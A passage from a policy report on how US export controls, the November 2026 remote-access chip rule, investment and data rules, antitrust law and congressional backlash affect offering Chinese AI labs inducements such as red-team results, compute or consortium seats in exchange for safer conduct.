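These exclusions work badly for AI safety. American law places the fewest restrictions on methods that anyone can read, including criminals, and the most on a private warning to one listed lab. If an American tester found a simple way to make GLM-5.3 help with a biological weapon, the responsible course would be to tell only Zhipu. Publishing the method would remove the licensing problem but also give it to attackers.

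Such a warning may not need a licence. The regulations cover technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce, operate or repair an item. Telling Zhipu that its model failed 9 tests out of 10 may not qualify, since a score contains no information about how to do anything. Detailed instructions for fixing the model probably would. The Commerce Control List also includes some tools for breaking into computers. In 2021 BIS exempted the disclosure of security flaws from part of those controls, but it had ordinary software in mind, so the exemption may not cover a report that a model will design a virus when asked.

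### Standards bodies after Huawei

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and people soon became afraid to do things that were legal. The IEEE, an engineers' association, stopped Huawei's staff from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the department clarified the rules.

Standards meetings were a bigger problem. Engineers from competing companies use them to agree on how phones and networks should work, and Huawei was one of the most active participants in 5G. American companies couldn't tell whether explaining a technical proposal with Huawei in the room was an illegal export, so some of their engineers held back while Huawei's continued to speak. The listing was therefore reducing American influence over the standards without reducing Huawei's.

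In June 2020 BIS allowed Americans to share some technology with Huawei to develop standards. It extended the exemption to all organisations on the Entity List in 2022 and broadened the range of standards work covered in 2024. The exemption covers EAR99 technology, items with only the lightest controls, and some encryption. Participants must intend to publish the resulting standard.

The exemption matters for AI safety because companies could write a standard for testing whether a model can hack. An American engineer could explain a proposed test in a meeting that Zhipu attended, even if the details were not yet public, but could not help Zhipu fix its own model afterwards. It is unclear how far the exemption protects a consortium that shares incident reports or compares unpublished results but never writes a standard.

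BIS made the exemption because excluding a Chinese company was reducing US influence. Supporters of inducements can make the same argument about AI safety standards, though it will persuade fewer people if American companies dominate the meetings anyway.

### The rule of November 2026

The rules described so far left a large gap for remote access. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese lab that couldn't import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

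On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the remote-access gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect immediately, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may revise it. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence because an executive order changed the government's terminology.

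A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies a significant amount of computing power. The requirement covers companies with a Chinese parent, so ByteDance can't avoid it by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. It also applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo.

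Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that a data centre needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, even if the chips were sold long before and its owner had no part in the original export. Putting the chips inside a foreign-made server doesn't remove the requirement, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content doesn't apply. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one risk losing access to future American exports. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of past arrangements "contestable".

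BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos or products to show a user. ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips to run TikTok's recommendations, but the data centre's operator would have to check that ByteDance used them for nothing else.

The second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to five countries where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore still equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it would need one if that data centre served Chinese labs above the threshold.

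### How many chips reach the threshold?

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. For a single chip,

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (length of the numbers in bits)

The factor of 2 is there because a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 989.5 trillion of these steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

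2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

With 16-bit numbers the chip runs half as fast, and its TPP is the same, 15,832. A data centre can therefore give Chinese companies access to up to 757 H200s, or about 95 servers with eight chips each, without crossing the threshold of 12 million. For Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is 333 chips.

The count covers a whole data centre, or several that the operator has linked to work as one. It also seems to combine all Chinese customers, since Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to such customers from the rest. If so, two Chinese labs with 400 chips each would put a data centre over the limit.

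The threshold of 757 chips is very low by the standards of a frontier lab. Used for 90 days at the 30 percent efficiency assumed earlier, that many chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 8 percent of what 10,000 H200s could do in the same time. Chinese companies were expected to rent the equivalent of a million H100s this year, more than 1,300 times the threshold, though across many data centres.

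It is a lot for safety testing, however. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes up one byte. Sixteen H200s have more than twice that, so 757 H200s could run 47 copies at once. An American cloud company could therefore offer an ordinary Chinese lab enough computing power for extensive tests before a release, without needing a licence under the new rule. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the largest such offer would be worth about $20 million a year, which would matter little to Alibaba but might matter to a smaller lab.

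To keep the lab from using the chips for training instead, the cloud company would have to monitor the lab's work or run the tests itself.

### Cloud services inside the United States, and access to models

Two important questions about the new rule don't have clear answers yet.

One open question is whether the rule covers data centres on American soil. It applies to data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement is triggered only by an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. A cloud company that buys its chips in Texas and leaves them there does none of these. The rule's summary also refers to "overseas data centers". On a literal reading, a Chinese lab might be able to rent chips in Texas that it couldn't rent in Malaysia. That would be a strange result for a national security rule, so a company would be unwise to rely on this reading without asking BIS.

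The other uncertainty is about API access, which means paying to use a finished model over the internet. BIS has long held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export, as long as the foreigner can't download the software and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. Wiley thinks the new rule narrows this position without completely reversing it.

But every answer from a model uses chip time, and the rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power. If API access counts, large customers would easily pass the threshold. Renting 757 H200s costs about $20 million a year at the assumed price, and ByteDance is on track to spend more than $1 billion a year with Microsoft. If even 2 percent of that paid for chip time in one group of linked data centres outside the United States, Microsoft would be at the limit. If API access doesn't count,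 a Chinese company can buy unlimited answers from models running on chips it isn't allowed to rent. BIS might settle whether API access counts when it revises the rule.

### The end of the control on model weights

In November 2026, the same rule also formally removed a restriction on the weights of advanced AI models. The Biden administration had created that restriction, entry ECCN 4E091 on the Commerce Control List, in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, issued as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* explains that the entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about twice as many as the 90-day run on 10,000 H200s. Almost nobody had time to comply before the Trump administration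 announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

An American company needs a licence to send a single H200 to an ordinary Chinese lab, but apparently doesn't need one to send the weights of a frontier model trained on many thousands of such chips. The Entity List and the controls on military uses would still apply. BIS could also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in April 2025 for Nvidia's exports of a weaker chip to China.

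The removal makes little practical difference for now, because no leading American developer seems likely to give away its model weights, which are its most valuable asset. It matters for ambitious proposals such as a joint American-Chinese lab, which would have to send weights to China routinely.

### Could a licence require safer conduct?

BIS reviews applications under the November rule case by case and can attach conditions to a licence. It could therefore allow a data centre to serve a Chinese lab above the threshold only if the lab let outsiders test its models before release. That access would be a real inducement. Because breaking a licence condition violates the regulations, the company holding the licence would have a strong reason to cut off a lab that broke its promise.

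The Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't seem to have done anything like this, even for the H200 sales it allowed under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

BIS may not make the decision alone. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China, which could make it easier to link licences to safety.

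### Investment, personal data and antitrust

Export law mainly covers goods, software and technology. Other laws apply when an offer involves money, personal data or an agreement between competitors.

Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 prohibit Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about a fifth of the operations in the 90-day run. For models above 10²³ operations, investors must notify the Treasury. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into statute and told the Treasury to revise the rules, so the details may change. Publicly traded shares and ordinary payments for services are generally exempt. A cloud company could pay a Chinese lab to run safety tests, but it couldn't give a frontier lab computing time in exchange for equity. The rules also cover joint ventures, so Goldstein and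 Salib's proposed lab would need a special exemption.

The Justice Department's rule on bulk personal data has been in force since April 2025. It restricts commercial deals that give Chinese companies access to sensitive data about large numbers of Americans, even if names have been removed. The rule covers, for example, health data on more than 10,000 people, biometric data such as face scans on more than 1,000, and the genomes of more than 100.

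A developer could break this rule by accident. For example, it might share 50,000 real user conversations with a Chinese lab to show how people trick chatbots into giving dangerous medical advice, and many of those conversations would describe the users' illnesses. The rule covers sales, licences and similar commercial transactions, so a free academic exchange might fall outside it, but an exchange in return for a safety commitment looks more like a transaction. The developer could avoid the problem by sharing artificial conversations or only a few dozen real ones.

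Antitrust law matters when several companies make an offer together. A company acting alone can generally choose its customers, so Anthropic could refuse to sell to any Chinese lab, or make an exception for labs that accept outside testing. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to sell only to labs that accept outside testing, a court might consider the agreement an illegal boycott. That legal risk is a problem because the condition works best when every seller imposes it.

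Good intentions would not be a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Courts are more tolerant of reasonable membership rules set by industry groups, but less so when the group controls something competitors need, which could include access to the world's best AI models.

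A Chinese lab might struggle to sue in the United States because American antitrust law largely does not cover harm that falls only on foreign customers. An American start-up excluded by the same agreement would have a better case. China's antimonopoly law applies to foreign conduct that affects the Chinese market, and Chinese regulators would probably be less sympathetic to the agreement than American ones.

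Companies can reduce the risk by publishing the conditions for joining, applying them to labs from every country and letting each seller choose its own customers. They can also ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The safest arrangement is for the government to impose the condition itself, through a licence or a statute.

### Six offers

In the table, an "ordinary lab" is not on the Entity List and has no known links to military intelligence or weapons programmes. US law bans none of the six offers outright, but a licence requirement for a listed lab usually has the same effect as a ban.

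| Offer | Ordinary Chinese lab | Lab on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| A published evaluation method | Free | Free |
| A private red-team result | Free, unless it contains controlled technology such as certain hacking tools | Licence needed for technical details and fixes. **Unsettled** for a bare score |
| API access to an American model | Free for small customers. **Unsettled** for very large ones, whose use might count as computing power | **Unsettled.** Remote use has not traditionally been an export, but any unpublished software supplied with it needs a licence |
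| Cloud compute | Free up to 757 H200s per data centre or linked group, if no other Chinese customers use it. Licence needed above that. **Unsettled** for data centres in the United States | Licence needed above the same threshold. **Unsettled** below it, and for data centres in the United States |
| A visiting researcher | Free for fundamental research and EAR99 technology. Licence needed for most controlled technology | Free for fundamental research. Licence needed if the visitor collects other technology for the lab. **Unsettled** if the visitor comes as an individual |
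| A seat in a safety consortium | Free, if members share no controlled technology and the benefits comply with antitrust law | Free for published work and most technology shared to write a public standard. Licence needed for other private technology. **Unsettled** for groups that write no standards |

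## What governments can offer, and how Congress has responded

BIS answers to the president, so a president who wanted to reward a Chinese lab could approve much of what export law would otherwise block. Congress can take that power away, as it did with satellites in 1998. In early December 2026, it was close to doing the same with the most advanced chips.

### What a president can grant alone

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 leaves most licensing decisions to the executive branch and largely exempts them from court review. Officials can approve an export, loosen a rule or attach a condition without a vote in Congress. The Trump administration allowed the H200 sales this way.

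Officials can also take a company off the Entity List. A committee from several departments, including Commerce, State and Defense, can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. The president can settle a disagreement.

In November 2023, the week President Biden met Xi, the Commerce Department removed a Chinese forensic science institute from the Entity List in return for China's help against fentanyl. China had wanted the removal. The institute is run by China's police ministry, and Commerce had listed it over abuses in Xinjiang. The two countries then resumed work against drugs, and in September 2024 China put controls on three chemicals used to make fentanyl. Some Republicans objected to the removal, and the House select committee on China reported that Beijing was still giving tax rebates to exporters of drugs like fentanyl, but Congress did not reverse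 the decision. This is the closest precedent for delisting Zhipu in return for safer conduct, although an AI lab could do much more with American technology than a police laboratory could.

ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, accepted far tougher terms in 2018. The Commerce Department had cut it off from American suppliers for making false statements after it violated US sanctions, and without American parts it almost stopped operating. After President Trump offered relief, ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty, replaced its board and agreed to host, for ten years, a compliance team chosen by the Commerce Department. Chinese companies will evidently admit American-approved monitors if the alternative is collapse. Few AI labs are in that position now, since they can rent chips abroad or buy from Huawei.

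The Senate voted 85 to 10 for a defence bill that would have restored the ban on ZTE. Negotiators dropped that provision, and the final law only stopped federal agencies from buying certain equipment from ZTE and Huawei. The next year, Congress barred officials from taking Huawei off the Entity List until they certify that it has met several conditions. No statute sets such conditions for removing Zhipu.

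A president can also open talks and make non-binding agreements, such as the incident channel that the two governments discussed in September. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report important agreements of this kind to Congress, but they don't need its approval. The next president can drop them, as Trump did in 2018 when he left the nuclear deal with Iran, which President Obama had never submitted to the Senate as a treaty. A Chinese lab would therefore be wise to discount any American promise that takes years to fulfill.

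A treaty would last longer but needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A president acting without Congress can't provide new money, which rules out a publicly funded joint lab, and can't waive a statute that doesn't allow waivers.

### The Wolf Amendment

Congress often limits contact with China through a funding rider, a condition attached to a spending law. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, wrote the best-known one. Since April 2011, it has barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral work with China or any Chinese-owned company. It also bars NASA from using the money to host official Chinese visitors. Spending laws last a year, but Congress has kept renewing the rider.

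Later versions allow an exception if the agency, after consulting the FBI, certifies to Congress 30 days in advance that the contact won't transfer technology or data that matters to national or economic security. The agency must also certify that the contact won't knowingly involve officials who have taken part in human rights violations.

The White House tested the rider within weeks, when John Holdren, the director of its science office, took part in talks with Chinese officials in Washington in May 2011. Justice Department lawyers argued that Congress couldn't stop the president's representatives from conducting diplomacy, and they may have had the better constitutional argument. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings. Congress, which controlled the science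 office's funding, cut its budget by about a third for the following year.

The same rule would apply if the science office held a workshop on AI safety with Zhipu. It doesn't cover CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department. Officials the rider doesn't cover may still act as if it did, because even NASA has misread it. In 2013 NASA staff turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on distant planets at one of the agency's centres, and some American astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf pointed out that the law covered only bilateral meetings, and NASA reversed the decision.

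### What the ban did to China's space programme

China's space programme has advanced quickly while the Wolf Amendment has been in force. It made the first landing on the far side of the Moon in 2019 and landed a rover on Mars in 2021. It finished assembling its own space station in 2022 and brought back the first samples from the Moon's far side in 2024.

The ban evidently didn't stop China from building the things it most wanted, though China might have moved faster with NASA's help. China had already sent astronauts into orbit by 2011, using technology bought partly from Russia in the 1990s, and American officials had kept it out of the International Space Station long before Wolf's rider. Exclusion gave China a reason to build its own station, but it is hard to say how strong a reason, because Chinese leaders had approved plans for one in 1992.

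American scientists also lost some access. When China offered samples from its 2020 Moon mission to foreign researchers, NASA had to certify to Congress that scientists with NASA funding could apply.

The exception has allowed the two countries to exchange safety information. In early 2021 NASA exchanged data with China's space agency about the orbits of their spacecraft around Mars, to reduce the risk of a collision. In 2025 a NASA official said that the Chinese agency had, for the first time, contacted NASA about a possible collision between satellites and offered to move its own. These exchanges did not help either side build better spacecraft. Similarly, a channel for reporting AI incidents would not help either side build better models, as long as officials reported what had gone wrong without explaining how the model worked.

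### The Science and Technology Agreement

President Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Agreement in 1979. It set a framework for joint research between the two governments, including rules on intellectual property, and they usually renewed it every five years. In 2023 Republicans on the House select committee urged the State Department to let it lapse, arguing that China used joint research to help its military. The Biden administration extended it twice, for six months each time, before it expired in August 2024.

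On December 13, 2024, the United States and China renewed their Science and Technology Agreement for five years from the date it had expired, but limited it to basic research between government agencies. The State Department said the agreement would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. The United States also obtained stronger terms on researchers' safety, access to data and settling disputes. Republicans objected that Biden's officials were constraining the next administration weeks before it took office.

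The agreement runs until August 2029 and doesn't forbid an AI safety project, but it gives one little protection. CAISI could arrange a separate exchange with a Chinese institute, and a university could work with a Chinese lab under the export rules, but neither could cite an established intergovernmental framework if Congress complained.

### Chinese AI in the federal government

Federal contracts would be a worthwhile reward for a lab that passed strict safety tests, but Congress has restricted Chinese labs' access to the largest federal buyer, the Pentagon. The defence law that President Trump signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek and other Chinese developers from its systems, with waivers for narrow purposes such as research. The Pentagon also lists Alibaba as a Chinese military company, and a separate law restricts Pentagon contracts with listed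 companies.

Civilian agencies have more freedom. Several, including NASA and the Commerce Department, have banned DeepSeek on their devices, and a president could lift those bans without Congress. The House committees that reported on Chinese models in November want to put a wider ban into law.

### What Britain and the European Union can offer

Britain can offer recognition and testing without asking Washington. Its AI Security Institute could test a Chinese model before release and tell the developer privately what it found. But the institute works closely with CAISI, and would need an American licence to give CAISI's unpublished methods to Zhipu. It might also lose CAISI's trust if it shared them with any Chinese lab.

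The European Union has a market of about 450 million people. Under its AI Act, the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations normally has to test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. A Chinese lab that offers such a model in Europe has to comply, even if it gives the weights away. This arrangement comes close to the conditional access that American companies and agencies have not tried. European politicians also don't have to defend it as a gift to China, because the same rules apply to OpenAI and Mistral. It is unclear whether officials can enforce the rules against a company that has no European office and whose model anyone can download.

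The most valuable inducement Europe could offer is access to ASML's best chipmaking machines. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government licenses their export and, under American pressure, has never allowed the best ones to go to China. Letting China buy them would add more to its long-term capability than any sale of H200s, so the offer would fail almost any test of relative gains.

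### From letters to statutes

Congressional backlash usually starts with something easy, such as a letter from one member asking a company for documents. The company normally answers because ignoring the letter invites stronger action. A committee can issue a subpoena, which legally compels testimony or records, or question an executive in public under oath. If enough members agree, Congress can cut off funding through a rider or pass a statute that takes the decision away from the president.

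Letters and hearings can change policy without any of the later steps. Companies give up business that isn't worth the trouble, and officials tighten rules before Congress does. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips came four days before the House report on Chinese models, while three House committees were looking into Nvidia. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia affair.

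Statutes are slow to pass and very hard to undo. The best example is the satellite controls Congress passed in the 1990s, after American companies explained to Chinese engineers why China's rockets kept failing.

### The rocket investigations

After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, American satellite owners were short of rockets. Two years later the Reagan administration agreed to let American-built satellites fly on China's cheap Long March rockets. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, Congress barred exporting satellites to China for launch but let the president waive the ban in the national interest, which Presidents Bush and Clinton did repeatedly.

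Three launches then went wrong:

- In December 1992 a Long March 2E lost a satellite built by the American company Hughes.
- In January 1995 another Long March 2E exploded with a Hughes satellite on board. Falling debris killed at least six people.
- In February 1996 the first Long March 3B veered off course seconds after liftoff and hit a hillside near the launch site. It was carrying a satellite built by Loral, another American company. The Chinese government reported six deaths, and some witnesses suspected many more.

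Hughes's engineers concluded that the two earlier failures happened because the fairing, the nose cone that shields a satellite on its way through the atmosphere, was too weak for the forces on it. They shared enough of their analysis for the Chinese to strengthen it. The Commerce Department had approved what Hughes disclosed in 1995, but Congress's investigators later decided that it should never have done so.

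After the 1996 crash, insurers refused to cover the next launch until outsiders had reviewed China's explanation. Loral led the review, and Hughes took part. Chinese engineers had blamed a broken wire in one part of the rocket's guidance system. The reviewers pointed out that this didn't fit the flight data and suggested checking another part, where the Chinese then found the fault. Loral sent a draft of the review to China in May 1996 without the licence that the State Department required. In 1997, a Pentagon assessment concluded that the disclosure had harmed US national security.

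*The New York Times* reported on the affair in April 1998. In June the House set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. Its five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously concluded that Hughes and Loral had made China's rockets more reliable, and that the advice might also help with future ballistic missiles, which use similar technology. In 1999 scholars at Stanford University accused the committee's report of overstating what China had gained. The companies maintained that they had only reviewed Chinese findings. In 2002 Loral paid $20 million to settle the government's case. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, paid $32 million in 2003.

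In 1996, President Clinton moved commercial satellites from the State Department's strict list of weapons to the Commerce Department's looser controls. In October 1998, months before the committee released the Cox report, Congress passed a law that moved them back and ended the president's power to choose which department controlled them.

### What the satellite law achieved

The Long March became much more reliable, with about 75 successful flights in a row from October 1996 until a partial failure in August 2009. American advice probably explains some of this, since the engineers found real faults. But China's space industry also overhauled its quality control after the 1996 crash, and the advice covered only a few parts of two rockets. Chinese engineers might well have found the same faults later, perhaps after losing another satellite.

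The 1998 law couldn't remove the knowledge China already had, but it kept China out of the commercial market for launching Western satellites, because almost all of them contained American parts. No foreign company launched a satellite from China between 1999 and 2005. China responded by building satellites and selling them together with a launch, first to Nigeria and then to Venezuela. The law didn't stop China from becoming a major space power. By 2022 China was launching more than 60 rockets a year, mostly for its own government and companies.

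American satellite makers also suffered, because the stricter controls covered sales to close allies. A French company could wait months for permission to discuss a satellite's design. *The Economist* reported in 2008 that American companies' share of the commercial satellite market had averaged 83 percent before 1999 and since fallen to 50 percent. The Aerospace Industries Association, a lobby group, estimated that these companies lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, since European manufacturers were improving and demand fell after the telecoms crash of 2001. But the European company Thales Alenia Space found buyers for satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched some of them.

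Congress gave the president back the power to loosen the controls in January 2013, and export licensing for most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department in 2014. China remained excluded from the looser rules. The mistake took about fifteen years to correct, even though the controls were hurting American companies.

These cases resemble AI safety advice more than chip sales. The accidents had killed people on the ground, so the outsiders had a legitimate reason to prevent another. But fixing the faults made the rocket both safer and better, and the engineers couldn't have separated the two. An American tester who explains why a Chinese model fails at a task may be in the same position, while explaining only how to make it refuse dangerous requests is easier to defend.

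### The Nvidia inquiry

In its inquiry into Nvidia, Congress is examining whether restricted chips reached China through other countries, and why the government didn't stop them. Much of the inquiry centres on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. House select committee chair John Moolenaar said in November that Megaspeed had obtained more than $12 billion of the chips and that investigators were examining whether some had illegally gone to China. He also asked why the Commerce Department hadn't updated the Entity List for a year, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026).

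House investigators questioned Jensen Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive, for more than 11 hours on December 1, and Nvidia's general counsel the next day. The House Select Committee on China reported that Huang had dropped his long-standing claim that chip smuggling was "fake news" and was softening his opposition to new controls. On December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export law (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). His prepared statement denied that the company had knowingly sold to anyone who diverted chips (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

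The senators were also investigating the government. They authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17. The committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, complained about Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and told Nvidia to preserve its records. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia profit at the expense of national security. The source is *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

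Nvidia had already started to adjust. Three days before the hearing, it announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track Nvidia chips for government audits.

### The chip bills

Three bills with support from both parties would write tighter controls into law.

| Bill | What it would do | Effect on inducements |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to advanced chips, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Removes the most tempting chip offer and exposes smaller ones to a public fight |
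| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Makes it easier to check where chips went, though not what a lab did with them |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines, with 150 days for allies to align their own rules | Limits what the Dutch and Japanese governments can offer |

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on Bloomberg's reporting, describes the proposed ban. The Trump administration already forbids these sales, so the ban would mainly stop a president from allowing them. If Trump signed it in December, it would last until at least June 2028.

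The 30-day window looks weaker than the ban. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can normally overturn an executive decision like this only by passing a measure that the president can veto. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never used it to stop one. But 30 days would give opponents time to hold hearings and embarrass the companies involved, and a Chinese lab would have to wait to learn whether it would get its chips.

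None of the three bills is law yet. Sponsors hope to attach all of them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the three bills were set to go into the Senate's version. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Scott was the last senior lawmaker who had to approve adding the three bills to the final text, and he did so on December 3.

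Congress may still drop the MATCH Act from the final defence bill. On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the Act was too broad and might have to wait until next year. The Dutch trade minister was about to travel to Washington to lobby against it. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and the Dutch government insists on deciding for itself what Dutch companies export. Both houses still have to pass the defence bill, and Trump has to sign it.

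Another bill, which Moolenaar and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer announced in June, would require American cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. This would help any company wanting to rent chips to a Chinese lab on strict conditions, since the company would have to know who was using them.

### Members of Congress who want an agreement

Some members of Congress have pushed for more contact with China. On September 18, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera, Sara Jacobs and 26 other House Democrats wrote to the secretaries of state and the Treasury to ask for a sustained dialogue with China on AI risks. They wanted shared standards and red lines for AI safety, a crisis channel, and work to keep dangerous AI from third parties. They also asked the administration to help American and Chinese AI researchers talk to each other, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks,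 Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

Five days later, 17 Democratic senators went further in a letter led by Chris Van Hollen, urging Trump to seek a formal agreement with Xi on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced AI, with technical ways to verify compliance. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, as IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported. They compared the task to arms control with the Soviet Union.

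No Republican signed either letter, and Democrats were then in the minority in both houses. The letters show that a member of Congress can safely ask for an AI agreement with China, but not that Congress would approve one. Neither IANS's account of the senators' letter nor the House members' summary mentions offering Beijing chips or anything else in return. The lawmakers asked both countries to accept limits because both were at risk.

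Warren signed the senators' letter and supports all three chip bills. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, was pressing Trump to restrict chips and chip-making machines in the same week. Moolenaar, one of the strongest advocates of export controls, said in November that it was important for Trump to talk to foreign leaders about reducing nuclear risks, although he expected no agreement. These lawmakers consider talking to China compatible with denying it hardware, and McGuire and Sheehan recommend roughly that combination.

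### Does every offer provoke Congress?

Critics of inducements predict that Congress will attack any benefit to a Chinese lab. The record supports a narrower claim.

| Offer | Reaction in Congress |
|---|---|
| Technical advice after rocket failures, 1993–96 | Select committee, and a statute that took away the president's discretion for 14 years |
| Talks involving the White House science office, 2011 | Legal complaint and a budget cut |
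| Removal of a police institute from the Entity List, 2023 | Criticism, but no reversal |
| Renewal of the Science and Technology Agreement, 2024 | Pressure to end it, then complaints about the narrower version |
| H200 chip sales, 2026 | Hearings, and a bill to let Congress block licences |
| ByteDance's talks to buy OpenAI's models, 2026 | Public criticism and a demand for a briefing |
| AI dialogue with China, 2026 | Letters of support from Democrats, and some Republican support for talks in general |

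In 2026, Congress reacted most strongly to hardware and least strongly to talks, which fits how much each adds to Chinese capability. Profit also seems to matter, because lawmakers find it easy to attack a company that profits from selling to a rival, and no comparable company profits from an incident channel.

The weak reaction to the talks is little evidence that Congress would accept inducements, because the dialogue gave Chinese labs almost nothing. The same lawmakers might object if officials promised chips or computing power at the next meeting. Having a Republican president hold the talks also helps limit opposition. In 2011 a Republican House cut the science office's budget after a Democratic president's adviser met Chinese officials, even though no technology had changed hands.

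Congress's response to sharing research is the hardest to predict. The exchanges between nuclear laboratories ended after the Cox report, although the official projects had concerned protecting nuclear material. The rocket advice was worth little to Hughes and Loral compared with the satellites, yet it did them more political damage than years of openly licensed launches. It was so damaging because it improved a technology with military uses and because Loral had given some of it without permission. An American company that published its safety methods, or obtained a licence before sharing them, would avoid the permission problem but might still improve a technology with military uses.

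Congress can also take a long time to react. Loral sent its draft to China in May 1996, and Congress changed the law in October 1998, after newspapers had made the affair a scandal. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, persuaded Congress to drop an earlier chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence package. Scott publicly backed the present bills only on the morning he questioned Huang, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. A company that helps a Chinese lab and hears nothing from Congress for a year can't assume Congress has accepted the help.
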